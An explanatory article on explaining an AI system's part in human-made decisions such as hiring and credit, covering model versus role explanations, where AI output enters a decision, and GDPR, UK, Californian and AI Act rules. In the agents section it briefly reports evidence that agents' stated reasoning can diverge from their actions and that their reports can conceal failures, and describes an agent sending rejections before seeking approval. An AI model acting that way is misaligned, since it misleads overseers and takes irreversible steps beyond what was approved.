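# Explaining the role of an AI system in a human-made decision

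## What does it mean to explain an AI system's part in a person's decision?

Lenders, employers, hospitals, benefit offices and courts often leave a decision to a person but first show that person the output of an AI system. A loan officer sees a credit score, a doctor sees a suggested diagnosis, and a judge sees an estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing. Explaining such a decision means explaining both what the system computed and what the person did with the result. Research on explainable AI deals mainly with the computation. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) describes explanations as a way for decision makers to see how a machine arrived at its recommendation.

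In a hypothetical case, an AI tool scores a job application 42 out of 100. A hiring manager sees the score and rejects the application, and the applicant asks why. One true answer is that the tool gave a 42 because the application showed short stays in previous jobs and no professional certificate. Another is that the manager rejected the application after making some use of the 42. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found in *Meaningful human involvement* that suitability or "fit" scores are a common output of recruitment software.

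*AI output* is whatever the system produces for people or for later steps: a score, ranking, recommendation, summary or draft. The *decision maker* is the person who formally takes the decision after receiving AI output, here the hiring manager. The *affected person* is the one the decision is about, here the applicant. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, here the employer, and the *provider* is the organisation that supplies it. A *model explanation* describes how the system got from its inputs to its output, while a *role explanation* describes how the output entered the final decision and what difference it made.

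### What a model explanation covers

Feature attribution, one common kind of model explanation, splits a model's output into the amounts that each input contributed. In the usual additive form, these amounts sum to the difference between the output and a baseline, such as the average output. If the average applicant scores 61, an attribution might assign −11 to the short stays and −8 to the missing certificate, which gives 42. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) gives a credit example in which an age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. Some attribution tools, such as LIME, build a simpler model, called a surrogate, that imitates the complicated one.

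A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, the application would have scored 60 if the applicant had spent two more years in their last job. An example-based explanation presents other cases that the system treats as similar, such as five past applications with nearly the same work history and scores in the low forties.

Suppose the employer has a perfect explanation of each kind, complete and faithful to the model. The manager's decision is still a mystery. Write *x* for the application, *s*(*x*) for the score that the tool computes from it, and *z* for whatever else the manager knows. The decision is then some function *d*(*x*, *s*(*x*), *z*). A model explanation describes *s*. It contains nothing about *d*, which can take very different forms:

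- The manager rejects every application below 50 without opening it. The score settled everything.
- The manager reads the application, finds it borderline and lets the 42 tip the balance. The score did part of the work.
- The manager sees no sign of a licence that the law requires for the job, rejects the application, and only then notices the score. The score did nothing.

The tool computed the same 42 from the same features each time, so the model explanation is the same word for word.

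This matters most with counterfactuals, because people read them as advice. In Górski's example, a loan applicant learns that they would have got the credit if they were 50 or younger. That is true if the model's output is the decision, but if a person makes the decision after seeing the output, the counterfactual is true only of the score. The applicant in our example could spend two years raising their score to 60 and still be rejected because they lack a licence.

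Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, found the same gap in a real hiring process. They examined a commercial recruitment tool that a municipality was thinking of adopting. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and produces a ranked list. The researchers modelled three ways of fitting it in:

| How the employer fits the tool in | What the tool does | Whom people assess |
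| --- | --- | --- |
| Light | Collects applications and checks hard requirements | Everyone who meets the requirements |
| Middle | Supplies a ranking to the selection meeting, in place of the participants' own scores | Everyone, but starting from the ranking |
| Heavy | Ranks candidates, and a threshold cuts the list | Only those above the threshold |

The software and any explanation of its scores are the same in every row, but the software's part in a rejection ranges from serving as an intake form to being the only filter. The municipality had not yet installed the tool, so the rows are models of a process, not observations of how people behaved in it. One of the three researchers co-owns the auditing firm that carried out the assessment.

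### What a role explanation has to state

A role explanation describes *d* for the case at hand. It must state what output the decision maker saw, when they saw it, what else they considered, and whether the outcome would have differed without the output.

A decision maker may see less than the system computed, or a result the system didn't compute at all. In the municipal tool, recruiters see a score for each interview question as well as the total, while candidates see only the total. A manager who sees only a total of 42 can't tell that one badly worded question lowered it. Brännström and colleagues also found that the tool sent a minority of candidates to human evaluators and that nothing in the output marked those candidates' scores, so a recruiter could have mistaken a human evaluator's score for the software's. Human evaluators take earlier answers into account when scoring later ones,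 whereas the software scores each answer separately.

When a person sees the score matters because someone who already has a view can compare the score with it. Under the municipality's existing procedure, the recruiter and the hiring manager each scored the candidates against the job requirements before they met to choose a shortlist. The middle design in the table removes this individual scoring. Participants would arrive without opinions and naturally start from the ranking. Accepting it would take no effort, but departing from it would mean going through each candidate's detailed scores. Brännström and colleagues infer that the design favours automation bias, the tendency to adopt automated output without enough checking. This is plausible given the workflow, but they did not measure it.

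An explanation of the model cannot show what else the person considered. The municipal tool ignores CVs by design, so a manager who reads a CV is using facts that no explanation of the score could include. This information can also be missing for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, the municipality's recruiters and managers chose their shortlist in a meeting, and nobody formally recorded their reasons.

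Whether the outcome would have differed without the score is the hardest of the four to establish. This is a counterfactual about the process, comparing *d*(*x*, *s*(*x*), *z*) with *d*(*x*, ∅, *z*), where ∅ means that the manager never saw a score. It is easy to confuse this with asking what a *different* score would have done. For the manager who rejects everything below 50, a score of 70 would have got the application past the cutoff. With no score, that manager would have had to read the application, and nobody knows what they would have decided, so sometimes the right thing to tell the applicant is that the answer is unknown.

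Decision makers sometimes explain for themselves what part an AI system played. In a case that reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016, a judge had sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing his scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. The judge later explained that the scores had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without them. The Supreme Court allowed scores to be used this way but ruled that they may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, doubted that judges could keep to this. He said in *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, a ProPublica report reprinted by Urban Milwaukee, that a high score makes the minimum sentence much less likely, all else being equal. The judge may have been right that the scores didn't change Loomis's sentence, but one case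 gives no way to check this, because the sentencing without the scores never took place.

Knowing for certain whether the score changed the outcome would not make the rest of the role explanation redundant. A manager might accept the score of 42 and reject an application without opening it, when they would have rejected it anyway. The score then made no difference to the outcome, but nobody considered the application. Readers can detect this rubber-stamping (approving AI output without considering whether it is right for the case) from the account of what the manager looked at.

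### Who needs the distinction

The applicant needs this explanation to know what to contest. If the tool misread the employment dates and the manager relied on the score, correcting the dates could reverse the rejection. If the manager rejected the application over the licence, the dates are irrelevant and the applicant should send proof of the licence. Applicants can easily contest the wrong thing. The municipal tool collects the answers first and then scores them one by one, but Brännström and colleagues note that someone who has chatted with it will tend to picture a single interviewer weighing their answers in context. A candidate who misunderstands the process in this way does not know which questions to ask.

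An employer can use this distinction to locate a fault. It would check the input data, the tool's settings or the provider if a score was wrong, and its own training and workflow if a manager misused a sound score. The municipal assessment found that the provider had not marked which scores came from human evaluators, and that the municipality had not recorded its shortlist meetings. Better explanations of the scoring model would not have fixed either omission, and together they kept recruiters, managers and anyone hearing an appeal from answering many of the questions their jobs required. Afterwards the provider had to disclose which candidates human evaluators had scored, and the municipality started logging its informal decisions.

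A court has to know whether to examine the system's reasons, the person's or both. US credit law already makes this distinction for the notices that lenders owe to people they turn down. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons in the notice must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the application was refused because of the credit score, the lender gives the factors that the system scored. If the application passed scoring and a loan officer then refused it, the lender gives the factors that the officer reviewed, even if the scoring system used the same ones. If the score fell in a "gray band" that didn't decide the application and the officer refused it after a further assessment, the reasons must come from both stages.

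The rule works well for processes with clearly separate stages. It works less well in the gray band, where the applicant with a score of 42 and a borderline file would fall. The lender has to list factors from both stages but need not describe how or why any of them counted against the applicant, so the notice can leave out how much the officer relied on the score. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) comes closer to a full role explanation for government decisions. It proposed that people refused a benefit or service, at every impact level above the lowest, be told how the system produced its output and how officers used it. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act also covers both the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

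Górski argues that technical explanations tend to be too complex to make the reasons for a credit decision clear, and that the law should also require a justification, meaning reasons that are acceptable under legal and social norms. He has a point, because knowing that age contributed 40% does not settle whether a lender may consider age at all. But a justification is not a role explanation either. A manager can write a defensible reason for a rejection afterward, and that reason may have played no part in it. A court reviewing the decision needs to know how it was actually made as well as whether it was defensible.

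### The framing trap

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) use the term "framing trap" for the mistake of judging a whole decision process by the properties of the model inside it. They define the trap as a failure to model the entire system over which a social criterion, such as fairness, is supposed to hold. Engineers normally frame the problem around the algorithm alone and ask how well its outputs match the data. Researchers on fair machine learning also ask whether the inputs and outputs are themselves biased. Selbst and colleagues want the analysis to include the people and institutions that act on the output as well.

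The main example is the risk score that a judge sees when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A provider might guarantee that, at certain thresholds, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. The guarantee assumes that judges follow the score. Some follow it uncritically, but others ignore it or depart from it more readily for one kind of defendant than another, and then the guarantee may be worthless.

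Suppose a hiring tool recommends rejecting 30 out of 100 applicants in each of two groups, so the provider can truthfully report no disparity. The manager then overrides the tool's recommendation for 10 of the 30 in one group and for none in the other. The employer therefore rejects 20% of one group and 30% of the other. The provider's report is still correct about the tool's recommendations, but it doesn't describe the employer's decisions.

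The error that Selbst and colleagues describe in work on fairness also occurs in explanations. An employer that answers "why was I rejected?" with a feature attribution is presenting one component of the decision process as the whole. This does little harm when the manager rejects every application scoring below 50 without reading it, because the attribution and the cut-off together are then close to a full answer. But somebody has to find out whether the manager did that, because the attribution cannot show it.

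The narrow frame also persists for a commercial reason. Programmers prize code they can reuse anywhere, as Selbst and colleagues observe, and a model of the process that includes one court's judges or one employer's managers does not transfer to the next customer. A provider can build model explanations into its product once and sell them to every customer. The deployer has to produce role explanations case by case, because they depend on what its own managers saw and did.

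## At what points can AI output enter a human decision?

AI output can enter a decision before the manager reads an application, by determining which ones they open; during the reading, as a score shown beside the application; or after the manager has made up their mind. The timing affects what the manager can still see and which counterfactual an explanation of the AI's role has to address.

| What the system does | What the person still sees | What drops out of view | The "what if" that matters |
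| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filters or ranks cases before anyone looks | The cases that get through | Everyone else | Would a different ranking have put this case in front of a person? |
| Shows a score or recommendation with the case | The whole case and the output | What they would have thought without the output | Would another score, or none, have changed the decision? |
| Summarises the evidence or drafts the reasons | The summary or draft, and the sources if they open them | Whatever the system left out | Would another accurate summary have led to another decision? |
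| Gives a second opinion after the first judgment | The whole case, their own view, then the output | Errors that they share with the system | Would a different output have changed their mind? |
| Checks a finished decision | The whole case, and a warning if there is one | Mistakes that trigger no warning | Would a warning have reopened the case? |

### Filtering and ranking before anyone looks

Suppose 1,000 people apply for five jobs. The tool ranks them by score, and the manager reads only the top 50 applications. The manager takes great care, phones referees, and hires the applicants ranked 3rd, 11th, 20th, 34th and 47th. The manager thought independently about those 50 and hardly followed the ranking, as anyone watching would notice. But the ranking alone ruled out the other 950, including the applicant who scored 42 and came 870th, because nobody opened their applications.

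Of the 995 rejections in this example, the manager chose 45, and the ranking and the cutoff together produced the other 950, or about 95%. The ranking also limits whom the manager can hire. If only 12 of the 20 strongest applicants reach the top 50, even a manager with perfect judgment can't hire the other eight.

The applicant might learn that two more years in their last job would have raised their score to 60, but that would only have moved them to the middle of the list, where nobody read the applications. If the 50th applicant scored 78, our applicant needed more than 78 to have their application read, and only one in ten of the applicants who got that far were hired. Someone also chose the cutoff of 50. If the manager had read 100 applications, a lower score would have been enough, with no change to the tool. An explanation to the 950 therefore has to include the cutoff and who set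 it.

Real hiring funnels are often less steep, but the initial screening still removes most applicants. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) analyses hiring records in which an average posting attracted 233 applicants. The initial screening removed roughly 85% of them, leaving about 36. Of those, 7 got beyond the first interview and 2 received offers.

A system can also sort cases without rejecting any. From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that put visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers scrutinised the riskier levels more closely. The Home Office said that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". According to *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024), applicants of certain nationalities were more likely to be refused and waited longer. This doesn't isolate the tool's effect, since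 officers might have refused more of these applicants anyway. The Home Office withdrew the tool before a court could examine it. But more scrutiny gives an officer more chances to find a reason to refuse, so the tool could have led to refusals for reasons the officer would have missed in a file marked low-risk.

Sometimes a system approves cases automatically and sends only the rest to a person. Under the rules of ETIAS, the European Union's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who don't need a visa, software issues the authorisation if its checks find nothing, and officials examine only the applications that produce a hit. An official therefore makes every refusal, but some of the refused travellers had their applications examined only because of a false hit.

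### Multi-stage profiling

Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, analyse processes like these, in which automated and manual stages follow one another. They test them against Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". A rule of this kind works best when there is one decision and either a person or a machine makes it. Binns and Veale find five complications, which all appear in the example of the 1,000 applicants:

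- A process can have enough human input overall and none for some of the people in it, such as the 950.
- It is unclear where the decision is. It could be the ranking, the cut at 50 or the manager's choice of five.
- The ranking could have shut out any of the 1,000 but actually shut out 950. The law leaves open whether a possible effect is enough to make a step significant, or only an effect that someone has suffered.
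- An early automated step can close off an outcome that no later human effort can restore.
- Attention to the final step draws scrutiny away from the steps before it.

Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, thought the last of these was perhaps the most important, because earlier automated decisions shape the options left to whoever makes the final decision.

Binns and Veale doubt that courts can find clear and consistent answers for many realistic processes. A Dutch court had already left one of these questions open in 2020, in a case about SyRI, a system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud. As *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts, the court agreed that submitting a risk report significantly affected the person concerned, but gave no opinion on whether the report was an automated decision. Davis and Schwemer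 (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, propose reading "decision" broadly, so that a ranking or recommendation can be a decision in its own right, even when a human decision follows. They acknowledge the objection that this reading could make the word "solely" redundant.

Locating the decision is easier for an employer explaining an AI system's role than for a court. The employer can tell the applicant at which step they were eliminated and whether a person was involved there, without having to pick one step as *the* decision.

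### Who drops out unseen in the municipal study

An employer can give that answer only if somebody in the organisation has the information. Brännström and colleagues base their whole account of transparency on this point. They treat transparency as answerability, meaning that a system is transparent to people in a given role if those people can get answers to the questions their rights and duties raise. For example, a candidate needs to know at what step they were eliminated, and an appeals assessor needs to know what the decision was based on.

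In the formal version, a role consists of a set of questions, some knowledge of how the process is built, and access to facts about particular cases. A recruiter who knows how the process is built can tell that the tool ignores CVs. To learn whether software or a human evaluator scored a particular candidate, the recruiter needs access to facts about that case, which the municipal tool didn't provide. The system is transparent to a role only if the role's knowledge and access together answer all of its questions.

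The researchers then followed candidates through the light, middle and heavy designs to see who would be rejected without human review. All three designs filter candidates on hard requirements, so even the light design rejects some people this way. For example, a candidate who enters the wrong answer about a licence could be rejected before a recruiter reads their application. The middle design rejects no one else without review, but the heavy design also rejects everyone below the score threshold.

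When people pay less attention to candidates, they can answer fewer questions about the decision. The researchers judged that a recruiter could establish whether a candidate met the criteria in the light design, but only partly in the middle design. In the heavy design, the recruiter could not do so at all for candidates below the threshold. The researchers reached a similar conclusion about whether the hiring manager could take responsibility for the decision, given how it was reached.

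An HR manager could not have reconstructed a past decision under the old procedure or the light design, because nobody formally recorded the selection meetings. The middle design makes reconstruction partly possible, presumably because the tool stores its scores. An employer can therefore have better records of a process in which people look at candidates less. These conclusions come from applying the framework to a model of the process, and nobody tested them by having recruiters or candidates ask the questions.

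### A score or recommendation shown with the case

When the manager receives the AI's score with each application, they can read every application before rejecting anyone. The score's effect on the decision depends on how much weight the manager gives it and how close the case is.

Suppose the manager would have rated our applicant 55 without the tool, and interviews everyone rated 50 or above. If the manager gives the tool's score of 42 a weight of *w*, the combined rating is 55(1 − *w*) + 42*w*, or 55 − 13*w*. This falls below 50 once *w* exceeds 5/13, about 0.38. So the applicant gets an interview if the score has a third of the weight, but not if it has half. An applicant with the same score whom the manager would have rated 80 gets an interview in both cases, since the combined rating is still 61 when the score has half the weight.

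Managers don't calculate like this, and they may never arrive at the 55. A manager who sees the 42 first forms an impression with that number already in mind. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research that found this anchoring effect: people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The main loss is therefore the manager's unaided view, even though the manager still has the full application.

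A recommendation gives the manager less information than a score does. If the tool displays "not recommended" for everyone below 50, applicants who scored 49 and 12 look the same. The manager may take the label for a finding about the applicant, when it also depends on a threshold that someone at the provider or the employer chose. The applicant who scored 49 should ask about the threshold as well as the score.

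### Summaries and drafts

A language model's output can shape a decision without recommending anything. Suppose the manager reads a half-page summary written by the model instead of each application itself. One summary of our applicant's career might mention six jobs in eight years, while another might mention two promotions and a run of fixed-term contracts that ended on schedule. Both could be accurate but easily lead to different decisions.

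The counterfactual is harder to define for a summary than for a score, because a summary can differ in many ways rather than just being higher or lower. It is also unclear what the manager would have done without the summary. They might have read the full application or only skimmed the first page. The best comparison is probably with other summaries that a competent reader would accept as fair. If the decision would change depending on which of these the manager read, then the choice of what to mention affected the decision.

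Mitchell and colleagues point out that long-form text often has no single correct answer to check it against. They also cite studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Omissions are harder to catch than inventions. A manager who doubts a claim in the summary can look it up, but finding what is missing requires reading the whole application, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Managers may also not notice the summary's influence on their decision, and researchers have used AI summaries in experiments to test whether people can report such influence.

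The employer can check summaries in bulk even if managers can't check them one by one. In its proposed framework for hiring engineers, *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) recommends comparing automated interview summaries with source material that people have reviewed, to look for omissions and for errors that affect some groups more than others. If a tool mentioned career breaks for some applicants and left them out for others, this comparison would show the pattern, which can't be seen in any single case.

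Search tools raise the same difficulty. Davis and Schwemer imagine one that finds similar past cases for an official deciding a welfare benefit claim. Even though the tool doesn't assess the claim, the official will get a wrong idea of what is normal if it retrieves four refusals and misses two awards.

AI-drafted reasons need separate treatment because they may come after the decision. If the manager has already rejected the applicant over the missing licence and a model then drafts a letter about short stays in previous jobs, the draft does not affect the outcome, but it will lead the applicant to contest the wrong reason. If the model drafts the letter before the manager decides, a well-written rejection waiting for a signature is hard to distinguish from a recommendation to reject.

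### Agents

An AI agent carries out a series of steps towards a goal, and each step can shape the decision. For example, an agent asked to prepare an interview list might write the search terms, open some of the applications, summarise those, and draft letters to everyone else. The manager then approves a list of ten names, perhaps without ever seeing the search terms, which may have affected the decision more than anything on the list.

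The phrase "human in the loop" does not distinguish between the different ways a person can oversee an AI system's decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates a person *in* the loop, who approves each decision, from one *on* the loop, who monitors the system and steps in for exceptions, and one *over* the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall results. A manager over the loop may know that the AI agent rejects 80% of applicants but know nothing about any particular applicant.

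Someone can approve a plan, confirm an action or inspect a result, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that they have different information at each point. If an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the paper calls the exchange "notification rather than control". This happens, for example, when an agent emails the rejections before asking the manager to confirm the shortlist.

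An agent's explanation of why it dropped an applicant is itself AI output, and it needs checking against a log of what the agent searched for and opened. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents' stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove their actions, and that agents' reports can conceal failures. Having users approve every step is not a complete remedy, because users who get constant requests for permission stop paying close attention to them.

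### A second opinion after the first judgment

An employer can reverse the usual order by having the manager read the application and record a first judgment before seeing the 42. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists making an independent judgment before seeing the recommendation as one of the known ways to improve oversight. Researchers have run trials comparing the two orders.

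This greatly helps explanation because the employer now has a record of something close to *d*(*x*, ∅, *z*), the decision without the score. If the manager wrote "interview", saw the 42 and changed this to "reject", the score almost certainly made the difference. The match isn't perfect, because a manager who knows that a score is coming may put less effort into the first judgment than they would if deciding alone.

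If the manager wrote "reject" before seeing the score of 42, the score did not change the decision. But a score of 78 might have led the manager to reread the application. So the applicant can truthfully be told that the manager would have rejected them without the tool, and still have a reason to care whether the tool read their employment dates correctly.

Agreement between the two opinions can also mislead, even when they were formed separately, because both may be based on the same error. If the applicant mistyped a date, the manager and the tool may both assess a three-year job as if it had lasted three months.

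None of the three municipal designs uses the tool this way, though the municipality could have kept its individual scoring and shown the tool's ranking afterwards.

### Checking a finished decision

The latest point of entry is after the decision. The manager completes all 995 rejections, and software compares them with the job requirements and flags 30 that look inconsistent. The manager reopens those and reverses four, so the software changed the outcome for four people. The absence of a warning is also an output, and it may have been wrong for the 965 people whose rejections the software didn't flag.

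A tool that reviews human decisions for inconsistency can catch only the kinds of error it checks for, which people easily forget when they call it a safety net. If it checks only rejections, it can add people to the interview list but not remove them, and if it checks only acceptances, it can remove people but not add them.

The EU's AI Act treats late checks as relatively harmless. As Palmiotto explains, a system can avoid the "high-risk" category if it only improves the result of a completed human activity and doesn't profile people. This exception makes sense for software that corrects the spelling in a rejection letter, but less sense for a checker whose warnings lead managers to reverse their decisions, since then the human activity wasn't really complete.

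### Several entry points in one case

Most real processes mix these arrangements. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits one such process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022. An employer submits a vacancy, and an analyst at the agency turns it into filters and keywords. A commercial platform, TalentClue, searches the candidate database and returns profiles, which the analyst can sort by chosen criteria. The analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer interviews and hires.

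A job seeker who hears nothing could have been excluded at any of these points. The agency can't tell which, because nobody records the choice of keywords, the make-up of the group left out by the search, or the analyst's reasons. The provider also keeps the platform's matching logic secret from the agency. Saying that the software filtered the job seeker out would be incomplete, because the analyst wrote the filter.

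The audit found no overall difference in outcomes between men and women, but in mid-salary vacancies women reached the shortlist at 79% of the men's rate. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the pipeline, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The data don't show how far the platform or the analysts were responsible for these gaps, and they don't include candidates' skills or experience. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, the firm whose auditing method the study applies.

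Better records would help show where AI output entered a decision. In *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion piece, the technology executive Tony Bader argues that companies should examine what a system ranked, filtered, summarised or set as the default, as well as recording who approved the result. But readers couldn't tell from even a complete list of entry points what each one contributed, because their effects can overlap.

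Suppose the tool misreads one of our applicant's start dates, so that a long job looks short. The error lowers the score to 42 and adds a line about short stays to the summary. The manager sees a low score and a summary that seems to confirm it, and rejects the application. The manager would have done the same after seeing only the score or only the summary, but would have offered an interview if the date had been correct. An employer that tested the two outputs by hiding one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither had mattered.

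## When does the law treat a decision as made by a person?

The safeguards that protect an applicant from an automated rejection often depend on what the manager did with the score. EU and UK data protection law and California's new rules impose special duties when a machine makes an important decision alone, but not when a person is sufficiently involved. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. Legislators and courts have since drawn the line between automated and human decisions in different places, and the EU's AI Act doesn't use that distinction to decide which systems to regulate.

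### What a deployer gains by pointing to a person

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. European regulators read it as a ban on such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer that relies on a contract or on consent must also let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 requires none of this if the hiring manager really made the decision, so employers have good reason to call their tools "decision support", but the rest of the GDPR still applies.

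Wrongly classifying a decision can lead to a large fine. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over driver accounts that its systems had deactivated for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that the decisions were fully automated and that Uber had told drivers too little about them. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed. It pointed to the human reviews in its current policies and said it had ended the disputed practices by 2022, as quoted in Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

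Showing that a person made a decision helps an employer less in the UK, where it avoids a set of duties, than in Germany, where it may avoid a ban. Since 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced the old Article 22, UK organisations may take significant decisions by machine alone if they provide safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for special category data, such as health or ethnicity.

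### "Solely" in the GDPR

In guidelines they adopted in 2017, European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22. They required meaningful involvement, "not a token review", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the literal reading, one click by a manager would be enough to avoid the article. The GDPR's own recital 71 seems to support that reading, since it gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what the article covers.

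On that reading, a manager who rejects every application scoring below 50 without opening it has not made a decision in the legal sense. A manager who reads our applicant's file and treats the score of 42 as the deciding factor has made one, as has one who rejects the application because of the missing licence.

The Dutch authority's 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention also requires a real rather than symbolic contribution to the decision. It considers the conditions in which reviewers work as well as their formal powers. A manager may have full authority to override the tool but only 40 seconds per application and a screen that shows only the total.

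### "Draws strongly" in the SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. After a bank refused a woman's loan application, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract (case C-634/21).

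The Court wanted to close a gap in the applicant's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would have no obligations to the applicant under Article 22. The bank would have obligations, but it usually wouldn't know how the bureau had calculated the score. In the case before the Court, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

One rejection can therefore contain two decisions, because the manager's "no" may be a human decision while the score of 42 behind it is an automated one. The SCHUFA judgment concerned a credit bureau, which resembles a provider that independently scores applicants and sells the results to many employers. The judgment fits less well where an employer runs the tool itself, because the score and the rejection then come from the same organisation. It would be odd if the applicant had less protection in that case, but SCHUFA did not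 settle whether they do.

The Court did not say how to measure "strongly", and the earlier weighting example shows why a measure would help. With a weight of 0.4, our applicant misses the interview because of the score, even though the manager's own view counted for more. At the same weight, the applicant with a score of 42 whom the manager would have rated 80 still gets an interview. If "strongly" refers to the weight, the answer is the same for both applicants. If it refers to the effect on the outcome, the manager drew strongly on the score only for the first. In the SCHUFA case, nearly all low scores led to refusals, which suggests that courts will consider the general practice.

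### "No meaningful human involvement" in UK law

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This puts into the statute a test that European regulators had to infer from the word "solely". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their performance at work. The UK's law enforcement rules, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), contain the same definition but cover only decisions with adverse effects.

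The ICO set out its interpretation in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- have the ability, discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

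These criteria apply to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unchecked. The draft resolves one of the complications that Binns and Veale found. When the manager reads only the top 50 applications, the other 950 applicants have had automated decisions, however carefully the manager considered the 50.

The person must also act before the decision takes effect. In an ICO example, a bank sets credit limits by algorithm, and staff look at a case only if the customer complains. Those decisions lack meaningful human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement either.

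Oddly, a manager could think harder about an applicant than most managers do and still not meet the training criterion on the draft's list. For example, the manager might read our applicant's file for half an hour, ring two referees and give the 42 a little weight without knowing how the tool produced it. The ICO would probably not treat the rejection as automated on that ground alone, since the list guides an overall judgment, but the text leaves the question open.

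In the ICO's example of sufficient human involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The example omits what the review involved. The decision was human if the manager checked for an explanation, such as a train strike, but it is hard to see what they added if they only confirmed that the system had counted correctly.

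The draft also excludes systems that merely apply a rule set by a person, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. A filter that rejects anyone who answers "no" to "do you hold the licence?" might also be excluded, because the employer made the rule and the software only applies it. Rejecting everyone who scores below 50 is different, because the tool evaluated the person to produce the score, even though the employer chose the cutoff. The European guidelines, however, list speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as an example of automated decision-making, even though such fines apply a simple rule.

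The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO has listed the finished guidance for "Winter 2026". Its report *AdTech 3.0*, dated 13 November 2026, still described the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. The code is not expected to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

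### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in 2025, and Rijo gives 1 January 2027 as the compliance date. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

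California's test is close to the ICO's list, and a manager who rejects unopened applications fails both. An earlier Californian draft also covered technology that substantially *facilitated* a human decision, for example by supplying a key factor. The regulator dropped that provision after businesses objected. The score of 42 that tips a borderline case would have been covered by the draft but probably falls outside the final rules.

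Colorado's 2024 AI law took the wider approach, covering systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision. This meant that the output helped to make the decision and could alter the outcome. A score that changes the outcome easily meets that definition, even if a well-trained manager has read every page. Legislators have since amended the law, starting with a postponement in 2025, so the 2024 wording shows one way to draw the line but is not a guide to employers' current duties.

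### "Materially influencing" in the AI Act

The AI Act regulates systems, so its main test comes earlier than the others. Before selling a tool, the provider must work out whether it is "high-risk". This depends mostly on whether the tool's intended purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment and selection. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because a person in the process doesn't change what the system is for.

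Article 6(3) offers a way out for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) sets out the four kinds of task that qualify:

| Task | What it looks like in hiring |
| --- | --- |
| A narrow procedural task | Scheduling interviews, or checking a professional licence against an official register |
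| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Correcting the language of a finished rejection letter |
| Detecting patterns in past human decisions | Auditing anonymised hiring records for bias |
| Preparing for an assessment | Indexing or searching application files |

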